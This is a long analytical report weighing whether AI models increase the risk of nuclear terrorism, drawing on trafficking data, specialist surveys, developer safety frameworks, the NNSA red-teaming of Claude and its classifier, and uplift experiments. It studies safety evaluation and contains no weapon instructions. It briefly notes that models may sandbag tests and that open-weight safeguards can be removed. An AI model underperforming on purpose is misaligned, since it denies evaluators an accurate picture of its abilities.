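Al-Qaeda's behaviour makes this last explanation more plausible. Mowatt-Larssen writes that its leaders chose weapons for their effect on a target, not because they were easy to obtain. In 2003 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, cancelled a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", so the decision not to attack was not evidence that al-Qaeda was unable to.

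### Fissile material on the black market

Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted to buy material, so their chances depended partly on how much thieves had to sell. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Nearly 8 percent of them (359) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, about 68 percent probably did not, and the intent behind the remaining 24 percent is unknown.

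States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. Environment Africa Magazine's *Global atomic energy agency IAEA reveals about 55 of 4626 nuclear* (2026) attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. The IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

Most of this material could never be used in a nuclear weapon. The lost or stolen items are mostly industrial and medical sources, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In the IAEA's figures up to 2023, only 14 percent of incidents involved nuclear material. That category includes natural uranium and thorium, so the share involving fissile material is smaller still. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 290 trafficking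 cases in the database by the end of that year. Twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, so fissile material featured in at most 5 percent of them.

Most seizures of weapons-usable material were also small, amounting to grams, according to Physics Today. A few reached kilograms, the last in 1994. Nuclear Engineering International describes confirmed trafficking as rare and mostly the work of opportunists who have a little material and hope to make money, although a few cases were better coordinated.

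A theft in what was then Zaire shows how badly the black market in nuclear material can work. Two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa in the 1970s. Some twenty years later, smugglers linked to Italian organised crime offered one of them to undercover police who claimed to represent Middle Eastern clients. The police haggled the price down from 40 billion to 22 billion lira, about $12.6 million, before revealing who they were. The rod held only a few hundred grams of uranium, enriched too little to be much use in a bomb, and nobody has found the other one. RAND suggests that with so many swindlers and undercover agents in the market, a genuine buyer and a genuine seller would have trouble finding each other.

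The Kinshasa case also shows why the statistics are weak. States report to the database voluntarily, and nobody searched vigorously for the rods during the two decades they were missing. Nobody knows how many sales have succeeded, so the lack of large recent seizures could mean that little material is for sale or that the better smugglers avoid arrest. If governments are still looking, the first explanation is more likely, because many of them have run stings and searches for thirty years and would probably have caught somebody with a large quantity.

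Roecker's 2025 assessment for the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives some reason to doubt that. Roecker writes that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. Heads of state discussed the subject at a series of summits from 2010 to 2016, but lower-ranking officials now deal with it. The organisation's index showed that security conditions in the countries with the greatest responsibility for nuclear material were deteriorating for the first time, as stocks of separated plutonium grew, governments shared less information, and violence and instability increased.

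The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for better nuclear security, so it has an interest in warning of neglect, and its index measures protection rather than thefts. Roecker identifies no current group with a programme like Aum's or al-Qaeda's. The nearest examples are extremists with some access to the military. Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who belonged to a group called the Order of Nine Angles, joined the army to advance its aims. In 2020 he passed secret details about his unit to other extremists before the unit moved to a base in Turkey that, Roecker says, houses American nuclear weapons. Melzer wanted to get his fellow soldiers killed, not to steal a bomb, and a court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. His case shows that a group can place a member in a sensitive job as well as recruit someone who already has one.

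Roecker writes only one sentence about AI as a source of bomb-making knowledge, saying that it could help an adversary learn faster. More of the assessment covers AI in attacks on nuclear facilities.

### Reading a handful of failures

Two serious attempts are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Even if half of them did, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. Each failure also had several causes. RAND lists possible reasons for al-Qaeda's, including well-secured nuclear material, too little expertise, poor contacts, the difficulty of managing such a project and a preference for other weapons, but does not choose between them. Nobody can test whether al-Qaeda would have succeeded with a better physicist.

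Some groups may have tried without anyone noticing. Mowatt-Larssen complains that analysts tend to treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. The warning is fair, but it would apply equally if there were no threat. In June 2003 the US government judged it highly probable that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within two years. No attack took place on the scale officials feared, and Mowatt-Larssen acknowledges that the reason could be that al-Qaeda was disrupted, that it set itself high standards or that its talk was empty.

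Hidden attempts to build a bomb would not necessarily make the danger greater. A group that used a bomb would not stay hidden, so any unknown attempts have failed, are unfinished, or produced a weapon that the group has kept in reserve. If most of them failed, the task is harder than the known cases suggest, but if a capable group is still at work, the danger is greater than it looks. Bin Laden claimed to have weapons in reserve in November 2001, when he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Most Western analysts did not believe him, and nothing found since has supported the claim.

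As far as anyone knows, Aum and al-Qaeda both stopped before they had any fissile material, which fits the view that material is the main obstacle. But neither got as far as building a device, and they might have failed at that too. "Superbomb" suggests that al-Qaeda would have struggled, and Aum's preference for biologists and chemists suggests that it would have as well. Even with uranium, groups that understood the problem so poorly would probably have been short of skill.

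## What nuclear specialists judge AI will change

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda pursued nuclear weapons before AI models could answer technical questions, so their records cannot show what difference a model would have made. Researchers have therefore asked nuclear specialists what they expect. Most expect AI to help people who are already capable, and they still regard fissile material as the main obstacle. Those who work on nuclear security worry more that a model could make material easier to steal than about what it could teach a group about weapons.

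### A survey of specialists

Bajema and Zarka ran the most systematic of these exercises, a year-long study published in September 2025 and funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. They read the existing literature, interviewed specialists and used the interviews to write a survey. They then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and imagined how things might develop over the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka favoured people who advise governments, because most writing on AI and these weapons was speculative and there was hardly any history to study.

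The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents rated statements on a scale for some questions and could explain their views in others. They answered only the parts they knew about, so most of the core nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 responses.

Bajema and Zarka summarise the result by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because it speeds up the work of people who already have expertise and resources but does not bring a novice up to their level. Across all three kinds of weapon, respondents expected the largest near-term effects in operational planning and disinformation. Most thought that AI could help with nuclear design work such as simulation if it had good data, but that secrecy, complexity and the need for practical skill would limit the benefit.

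A central point of the study is that a model is only as good as the data it learns from, and most data on nuclear weapons is secret. This argument is strong for specialised models, such as one that predicts how a new warhead would perform, but weaker for general models that reason from published science. The Livermore physicists had no secret data either, and Bajema and Zarka's own appendix describes the basic science as simple and well documented in public. Secrecy probably limits AI's help with advanced weapons more than with crude ones.

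They also ask why anyone would need AI for problems that weapons programmes solved decades ago. Their interviewees complained that risk analysts expect too much originality from terrorists, who mostly stick to methods they know. That is a good reason to doubt that a group would use AI to invent something new, but the group would still have to learn the old methods, and AI might be more useful for that.

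Many interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. This seems right for a lone amateur but less so for a group like Aum, whose scientists had mostly trained in other subjects. A biochemist would have basic questions about nuclear physics but would already know how to run a laboratory.

The study is not entirely consistent about who would gain most from AI. The main text names states with strong technical resources, while the appendix suggests that AI would help countries starting out more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Together, these judgements imply that the largest gains would go to a technically strong country without nuclear weapons. For non-state actors, the appendix's nuclear section mentions only better reconnaissance, which has more to do with the security of sites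 and staff than with weapon design.

### Robots and automated manufacture

The main exception Bajema and Zarka allow is AI combined with machines that do physical work. They write in their appendix that AI together with robotics and 3D printing could help overcome the tacit knowledge barrier (a form of deskilling), shorten a programme and make it harder to detect.

The survey respondents were more cautious, expecting modest gains in general manufacturing and doubting that the new machines would help much with the most specialised parts. The two views are compatible, since one describes what might become possible and the other what the respondents thought likely. Bajema and Zarka also point out that automation can create a need for new tacit knowledge, because a team has to learn to use unfamiliar equipment.

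Combining AI and nuclear expertise would also be hard to organise, because AI developers and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same institutions. Bajema and Zarka expect bureaucratic inertia and poor coordination to slow even governments that try. Iraq and Libya had similar trouble with older technology. A small group would have less bureaucracy, but it would have to recruit both kinds of specialist or rely on commercial products that need neither.

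Better machines would help a state more than a terrorist group, because a group with no enrichment plant gains nothing from knowing how to run one more efficiently.

### From weapon knowledge to guarded sites

Concern about AI has changed since the National Academies published their study of nuclear terrorism in 2024. The study committee worked for 18 months, reviewed classified programmes and wrote a classified annex. It did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon or an improvised device. It thought such an attack would require a state to help the attackers, lose control of its weapons or material, or collapse. It also worried about the growing supply of material, because the world's stocks of separated plutonium had recently risen by more than 17,000 kilograms, mostly because of civilian nuclear power.

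The committee ranked expertise below material as a barrier to a crude device, but it also wrote that states control almost all expertise in nuclear weapons design. Both statements can be true if a crude device takes far less expertise than a state's weapon. Bunn and Wier believe it does and Mueller's experts doubt it, so the committee's ranking depends on a disputed judgement.

The National Academies said little about AI in the study, and discussed it mainly as a source of disinformation that could spread panic or hinder the emergency services after an attack. The committee did worry that technical information online might encourage groups to look for material. This concern is about intent and resembles Levi's point that plotters are more likely to try if they expect to succeed.

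In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, brought AI developers together with specialists in nuclear security. In the Vienna Center's account, published in December 2025, Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings, in July and October, and several consultations. The Frontier Model Forum's account, published in January 2026, also mentions in-person workshops. Neither account gives the number of participants.

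The discussions covered civilian nuclear material and sites, but not weapon design. The specialists considered the most serious outcomes to be the theft of enough material for a possible nuclear device and sabotage that released a large amount of radiation. Only theft could lead to a nuclear explosion.

The Forum explains that AI's help with weapons is difficult to assess without classified information, so it studied an earlier step, the protection of the material that any terrorist bomb requires. This was sensible, but the participants never compared the difficulty of getting material with the difficulty of building a weapon. The view that material is the "principal bottleneck" was more a premise of the discussions than a result. Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier's 2006 article for the claim that a group might build a crude device from public information. The workshops therefore add little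 new evidence about how hard it would be to build a bomb with stolen material.

Participants gave informed opinions about AI and security, and some were unsure how much the latest models would add to existing threats, because older software could already search large amounts of data. Lackner and Kara also note that the most dangerous sites would probably still require physical access, which a model cannot provide.

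The Forum concludes that, because material is the bottleneck, it may be better to concentrate on strengthening site security than on the capabilities of AI models. That may be right, but it does not follow from the premise alone. In Bunn's model, which multiplies probabilities, raising a group's chance of building a working device by a quarter adds as much risk as raising its chance of acquiring material by a quarter. So even an analyst who believes that material is the main constraint has a reason to care about what people can learn from AI models.

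There are better arguments for putting site security first. Guards and locks protect material against any group, whether or not it uses AI. Lackner and Kara add that anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and that some developers will never install adequate ones. They conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the people who protect nuclear sites. That conclusion suits AI companies, whose trade body funded the workshops, but the argument about open-weight models holds regardless.

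Lackner and Kara want developers to prevent models from piecing together sensitive details about sites that are not public. The Forum suggests that developers could keep some information out of training data or use filters to flag worrying requests.

The shift in concern means that the people who run nuclear sites need to review their computer security, their suppliers and the training that helps staff recognise deception. The civilian nuclear industry publishes a good deal about safety so that the public can scrutinise it, which was less of a risk when readers had to request documents and work through them by hand. Lackner and Kara think governments may also need to reconsider how much to publish. More secrecy, however, would make it harder for residents and independent engineers to notice when a plant was unsafe.

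### The Asilomar meeting

In April 2026 more than 100 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. They came from AI companies, American national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities, according to *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which organised the meeting. According to the programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), the opening panel was to discuss whether AI had affected the technical barriers facing non-state actors as much as those facing states. The barriers it listed included those to making a crude nuclear explosive.

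In June, the organisers published seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). They say they based the principles on the participants' discussions, but the five organisers adopted the text themselves. The principles therefore state what the organisers think should happen, and do not show how many participants believe that AI makes a terrorist bomb more likely.

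Some of the principles concern other dangers, such as AI launching nuclear weapons without human approval. The fourth is that developers should assess new capabilities before releasing a model, consider whether the model lowers practical barriers to proliferation, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The seventh is that nuclear and biological sites should be better protected against AI-assisted attacks, including theft. The organisers thus kept weapon knowledge as a concern alongside site security, whereas the Forum had suggested concentrating on site security.

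They also give AI companies "a special responsibility" for anticipating nuclear and biological risks, while Lackner and Kara expect the nuclear security community to carry most of the burden. They differ partly because they are discussing different tasks: examining a model before its release, which only its developers can do, and guarding a site, which only its operators can do. Both groups want regular contact between AI developers and nuclear security specialists. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain that this contact matters because companies may discover a new capability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it is dangerous.

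Governments have made less progress. Herzog and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft. Herzog and colleagues also warn, as Herzog and Allison did earlier, that AI may eventually help countries or groups get past the bottlenecks to building a bomb.

### How far to trust the specialists

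These exercises differ in size and sponsorship, and most of them collected their opinions before 2026.

| Source | When specialists gave their views | Known number of specialists | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | 18 months up to 2024 | A committee, with outside briefings | Study directed by Congress |
| Bajema and Zarka | The year up to September 2025 | 20 to 42 for most core nuclear questions | Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
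| Lackner and Kara | July to October 2025 | Not published | Frontier Model Forum |
| Frontier Model Forum | Workshops during 2025 | Not published | Frontier Model Forum |
| Berke and colleagues | April 2026 | More than 100 attended | A private donor |

The last four sources are not fully independent of each other. The Forum's account and Lackner and Kara's describe the same collaboration, so they count as one source. The Austrian foreign ministry and the James Martin Center founded the Vienna Center, and the James Martin Center also organised the Asilomar meeting. Bajema and Herzog work at the James Martin Center, and Zarka and Lackner work at the Vienna Center. The speakers at Asilomar included Lackner, staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a former director of the agency that funded Bajema and Zarka.

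Agreement within such a small circle is weaker evidence than agreement among people who did not know each other. Herzog, however, expects AI to replace much more expertise than Bajema and Zarka do. The National Academies committee is a more independent source, but it gave little thought to using AI to teach.

Bajema and Zarka collected more than 200 pages of survey results but published only a brief overview, which uses phrases such as "most respondents" without giving percentages. If 20 people answered a question, "most" could mean 11. Even if 60 percent of 30 randomly chosen specialists agreed with a statement, the true share among all specialists could be roughly 40 to 75 percent. These respondents were not a random sample, and most came from the United States and its allies. The overview also contains no estimate of how much AI would change a group's chances of success, so it can't supply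 values for a model like Bunn's.

Sponsorship is a greater concern for the Forum's conclusions than for Bajema and Zarka's. AI companies benefit if attention moves from their models to physical security at sites run by others, whereas a defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction has little to gain from hearing that a new danger is modest. But Bajema and Zarka had their own purpose, since they presented their main arguments as caveats to what they call the "sky is falling" hypothesis.

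The timing of the specialists' views matters most for their judgements about AI. On April 7, 2026, the day before the Asilomar meeting, the AI developer Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to Herzog and colleagues. The specialists who answered the survey and attended the Forum's workshops had given their views months earlier. This advance does not affect their point that a model cannot make uranium, and it provides little evidence about practical skill in building a weapon. It does strengthen their case for paying attention to the security of nuclear sites, which rely on software as other industrial sites do.

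Nuclear specialists are also better judges of nuclear material than of AI. Lackner and Kara say that few people are expert in both, and Bajema and Zarka warn that specialists used to a slow-moving field may become complacent about how fast AI changes. Their opinion that material is hard to get therefore deserves more weight than their opinion that AI offers novices little help, and the second opinion depends on what the models of 2024 and 2025 could do. Bajema and Zarka recommend frequently testing a wide range of models to measure uplift, and AI developers have started running their own tests of models on nuclear topics.

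## Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons

Secrecy makes it hard for developers to test what their models know about nuclear weapons. The most revealing questions are about classified information, so a company's own staff usually can't write them or tell whether an answer is right. Government specialists can do both, but they can't publish the results. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in January 2026 that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design good tests or decide what result should count as dangerous. It also found it hard to name nuclear knowledge that would be harmful on its own, apart from the danger to the sites that hold material.

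There are several ways to test a model for dangerous knowledge. A developer can score its answers to a fixed set of questions, or have specialists try to get dangerous help out of it, which the industry calls red-teaming. A more expensive method compares people who have the model with people who don't, and so measures uplift directly. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list ten earlier studies of uplift that involved human participants. Nine of them were wholly or mainly about biology. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

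### The American government's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has staff with the secret knowledge needed to check a model's answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

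Anthropic got competent testers from this arrangement, but the public learned very little about the results. Anthropic's 2025 account of the work describes a year of red-teaming without reporting what the NNSA learned about Claude's knowledge. The company went on releasing models, which suggests that the agency found nothing alarming enough to stop the releases, but outsiders can't check that.

The collaboration did produce a tool that Anthropic could describe openly. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds. To test the classifier without using secret material or customers' data, Anthropic generated artificial prompts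 from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 worrying ones.

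Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for estimating how often a classifier raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still get through 80 of them without an error about one time in five. That rate would matter a good deal in practice because real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless. If, to use invented figures, users held 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear topics and ten worrying ones, the classifier would raise 2,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. Only about one flag in 200 would be worth acting on.

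Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic writes that the classifier performed well overall, but gives error rates only for the artificial prompts.

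None of these numbers measures what Claude knows. The classifier detects worrying conversations, and a question can be worrying whether or not the model can answer it. The work is better evidence about model safeguards than about uplift.

### How the companies rank nuclear risk

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what results would require more protection. OpenAI has consistently placed nuclear weapons below biological ones. In April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework* named three areas for close tracking, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biological and chemical capabilities, but not nuclear and radiological risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put those risks in a lower group, for research into areas that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

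In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the older one remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework includes nuclear weapons in its main weapons category, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mostly against biological and chemical threats, and tests biological capabilities first because it considers the potential harm greater. It gives further reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently: making one takes a lot of expertise, much of it classified; a builder would face physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment; and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

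These reasons differ in strength. The physical barriers are a reason to expect less harm from a model that shares weapons information, and specialists mostly agree about them. The secrecy of weapons expertise is a weaker reason, since the Livermore physicists produced a credible basic design without access to any secrets. The last reason shows only that OpenAI cannot determine the size of the risk by itself, so the company says it will keep consulting national security officials.

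The ranking also affects what OpenAI's tests could reveal. The company defines its second tier of weapons capability as meaningfully helping a novice create known biological or chemical threats. Its third tier covers new threats that an expert could develop with the model, such as a new biological agent, and machines that could produce a biological threat from start to finish. Under these definitions, a model could teach nuclear engineering very well without reaching the second tier.

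Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and does not rank them against each other. A model reaches that level if, in scenarios the company has chosen, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The April version also added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google's earlier *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on its Gemini 3 Pro model called the whole group "information risks".

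Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so under Google's definition even a small rise in the chance of a nuclear explosion might count as severe. But the result depends on the scenarios used. A single level for four kinds of weapon can also hide differences between them. Gupta and colleagues found such differences and concluded that developers should evaluate each kind separately.

Each company also has to decide what to compare its model with. For its second tier, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do. If they are just as capable and less protected, one more model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the help available to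 everyone can keep rising even though no single release seems to add much. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids that problem.

Anthropic's announcements from late 2026 concentrate on biology and cybersecurity. In its September system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) followed in November. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November models' system card, also has a separate section on biological threats.

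This emphasis matches the priorities OpenAI explains publicly, and a public card would omit any classified findings. The emphasis is therefore not evidence that the models are poor at nuclear physics.

### An experiment about smuggling

Gupta and colleagues ran one of the few published studies to measure nuclear uplift with a comparison group. They work at Amazon, which was testing an unreleased model, and at the research firm Nemesys Insights. They said earlier studies had defined novices, baselines and dangerous results too differently to be compared, so they decided in advance whom to test, which parts of an attack to include and how large an improvement would count.

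The researchers wanted participants with a little relevant training. They argued that people with none could not act on a model's instructions, and that experts could already plan an attack without AI, so including experts would reveal little about who gains that ability from a new model. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants therefore needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science.

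For the nuclear part, Gupta and colleagues set a maximum of two courses in nuclear science but no minimum. They reasoned that an introductory course in nuclear physics teaches little about weapons design. They also thought the main danger was that someone would illicitly acquire and smuggle fissile material, and no standard academic course teaches how to do that. A person with no training is therefore about as well prepared as a person with a little.

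Each nuclear participant played a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, and wrote a plan for getting enough material for one weapon and moving it to another country. The participants did not design a weapon, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

The nuclear part had 135 participants in three groups. One group of 46 wrote plans with the model's help, and another of 44 had only an ordinary search engine. The remaining 45 used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

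| What the study measured | Level that counted as a warning | Nuclear result | Warning level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the search engine | Statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale | None that large | No |
| Instruction at expert level | 10% of cases | 26% | Yes |
| Conversations containing scientific or technical instruction | 70% | 97% | Yes |
| Estimated chance of delivering the material | 17% | 8% | No |

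The model often explained things as well as an expert teacher, but the people who used it did not produce substantially better plans. Perhaps they could find the same information with a search engine, or perhaps smuggling is hard because it takes contacts, money and luck, which good explanations don't provide. Either reason would fit the view that obtaining nuclear material is the harder problem. The model helped substantially only in the radiological part of the test, and Amazon added safeguards and retested it before releasing it more widely.

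The nuclear result is weaker than it looks because of how the study defined a material improvement. A plan's chance of success had to rise by at least ten percentage points. The technical specialists gave the model-assisted nuclear plans an average chance of 8 or 9 percent, so the rise would have fallen short of ten points even if every plan written without the model had no chance of success. A rise from 4 to 8 percent would not have counted, although it would double the overall risk in a model like Bunn's. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, had more room to improve, but none of them reached the required level.

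The warning level of 17 percent is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues based it on 23 known thefts and illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in all but four. With so few cases, the true share in which material is not recovered could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 37 percent, and the count leaves out any theft that nobody noticed.

Some features of the design would have exaggerated the model's help. The people who revised their plans with the model had four more hours, and no group had the same extra time without it, so the time alone could explain part of any improvement on the second day. Other features would have understated the model's help. Participants had six hours on the first day, whereas a real plotter would have months. The imaginary smuggler's budget was also small, a twentieth of the $1.5 million that al-Qaeda tried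 to spend on uranium in 1993.

Leaving out experts is harder to defend for nuclear weapons than for other kinds of weapon. Gupta and colleagues assume that skilled people could already mount an attack, but no non-state group, however skilled, has built a nuclear bomb. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who ran a Pakistani reactor before advising al-Qaeda, would have been too expert to qualify for the study, though he probably didn't know enough to build a weapon. Many nuclear specialists expect AI to help people like him more than novices. A biochemist from Aum Shinrikyo could have taken part, because the study limits only how many nuclear science courses participants have taken, but it doesn't distinguish such people from participants with no science background.

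The paper also recommends, as a medium priority, finding out why the model helped users reach expert-level nuclear plans in a calibration test.

### What a good score means

A correct answer shows that a model has explicit knowledge, but not that the person asking needed the model to find that knowledge or could act on it. Gupta and colleagues included a group without the model, so they could check whether people needed it. It is harder to test whether people could act on the answers, because specialists judging a written plan can only guess how its writer would cope in a workshop.

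Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a subject will probably be no use as an adviser on it. OpenAI likewise says that some of its own tests can rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level but cannot establish that it has. Even a low score can mislead, because a model may refuse to answer due to its safeguards or underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging" and lists as a separate subject for research. OpenAI therefore treats the ability it finds in one round of testing as a minimum.

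Tests of this kind become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can no longer rule anything out. This had already begun to happen in the Amazon study, where the model gave expert-level instruction in every field. Gupta and colleagues concluded that such instruction was now "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". Developers can write harder questions, but for nuclear weapons these increasingly involve secret information.

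Governments have to act on this evidence anyway. Gupta and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may be responding to a danger that turns out to be small, but if they wait for proof they may be too late. Secrecy makes the dilemma worse for nuclear weapons, because the American government may hold evidence that other governments, most AI companies and independent researchers cannot see.

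### Models that do original research

By late 2026 the best models were doing research and engineering as well as answering questions. Anthropic reports that during testing its November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, and helped engineers finish software projects that would otherwise have been infeasible.

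A model that can solve open problems in physics probably has the general scientific ability that the Livermore experiment required of its young physicists. Testing whether such a model knows some fact about nuclear physics is no longer very interesting. This ability also weakens one of Bajema and Zarka's 2025 arguments, that public models make plausible errors only an expert would notice. The models still make errors, but a novice relying on one in 2026 is better placed than a novice was when most of the specialists gave their opinions.

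Long tasks are a bigger challenge to existing tests. A person using a chatbot has to divide a project into questions, which is difficult without knowing the subject. A model that works for 30 hours towards a goal can do more of this itself. Gupta and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which participants held long conversations with a model over one day but still ran the project themselves. Their result therefore provides little evidence about a model that could do most of the planning, and they expect to recalibrate their thresholds as models improve.

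The electronic devices bear more directly on the dispute over tacit knowledge, because they worked when someone built them. A model evidently can turn explicit knowledge into a working design, at least in electronics, where published examples are plentiful, standard parts are cheap and a builder can try again after a failure. A group with a single stock of stolen material would have none of these advantages. The devices are good evidence that models can help with ordinary engineering, some of which any weapons project would need, but poor evidence that a model could get a novice through the work peculiar to nuclear weapons.

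The tests so far do not show how much an excellent adviser would help a group that already had fissile material. Finding out would require practical tests lasting weeks or months, and researchers have done most of their practical tests in biology.

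## Whether AI help turns into practical work

AI could help a group that lacks practical skill by coaching its members until they have the skill themselves, or by doing the skilled work for them through software or machines, a form of deskilling. Neither approach seems to have had a public trial in nuclear work, judging by the list of uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues compiled. The laboratory trials on that list are in biology, and their own nuclear study went no further than written plans.

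Biology is a reasonable substitute because novices can safely do harmless versions of the work. Biologists also disagree about tacit knowledge much as nuclear specialists do. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring and depends partly on muscle memory. However, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

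### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the largest trial, held in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Each participant worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The organisers told participants what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

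The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks: organisers' planning assumption | 40% | 19% |
| Three core tasks: forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 27% | 12% |
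| Three core tasks: result | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells: result | 69% | 55% |

Only four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and had expected novices without AI to do better than they did. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

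The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, so the sponsor's interests could have had little effect on the result.

A bigger problem is that with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. By pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

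Bunn's model shows how wide that range is. It uses a 40 percent chance of producing a working device and finds a ten-year risk of 29 percent. Multiplying the 40 percent by 1.4 would raise the ten-year risk to about 38 percent. The bottom of the range would lower it to 22 percent, and the top would make success at this step certain and roughly double the risk. These are not forecasts, because the trial tested biology students and Bunn's model assumes a capable group. But even if the trial's result applied directly to nuclear weapons, it would be compatible with AI making no difference and with AI giving perfect help.

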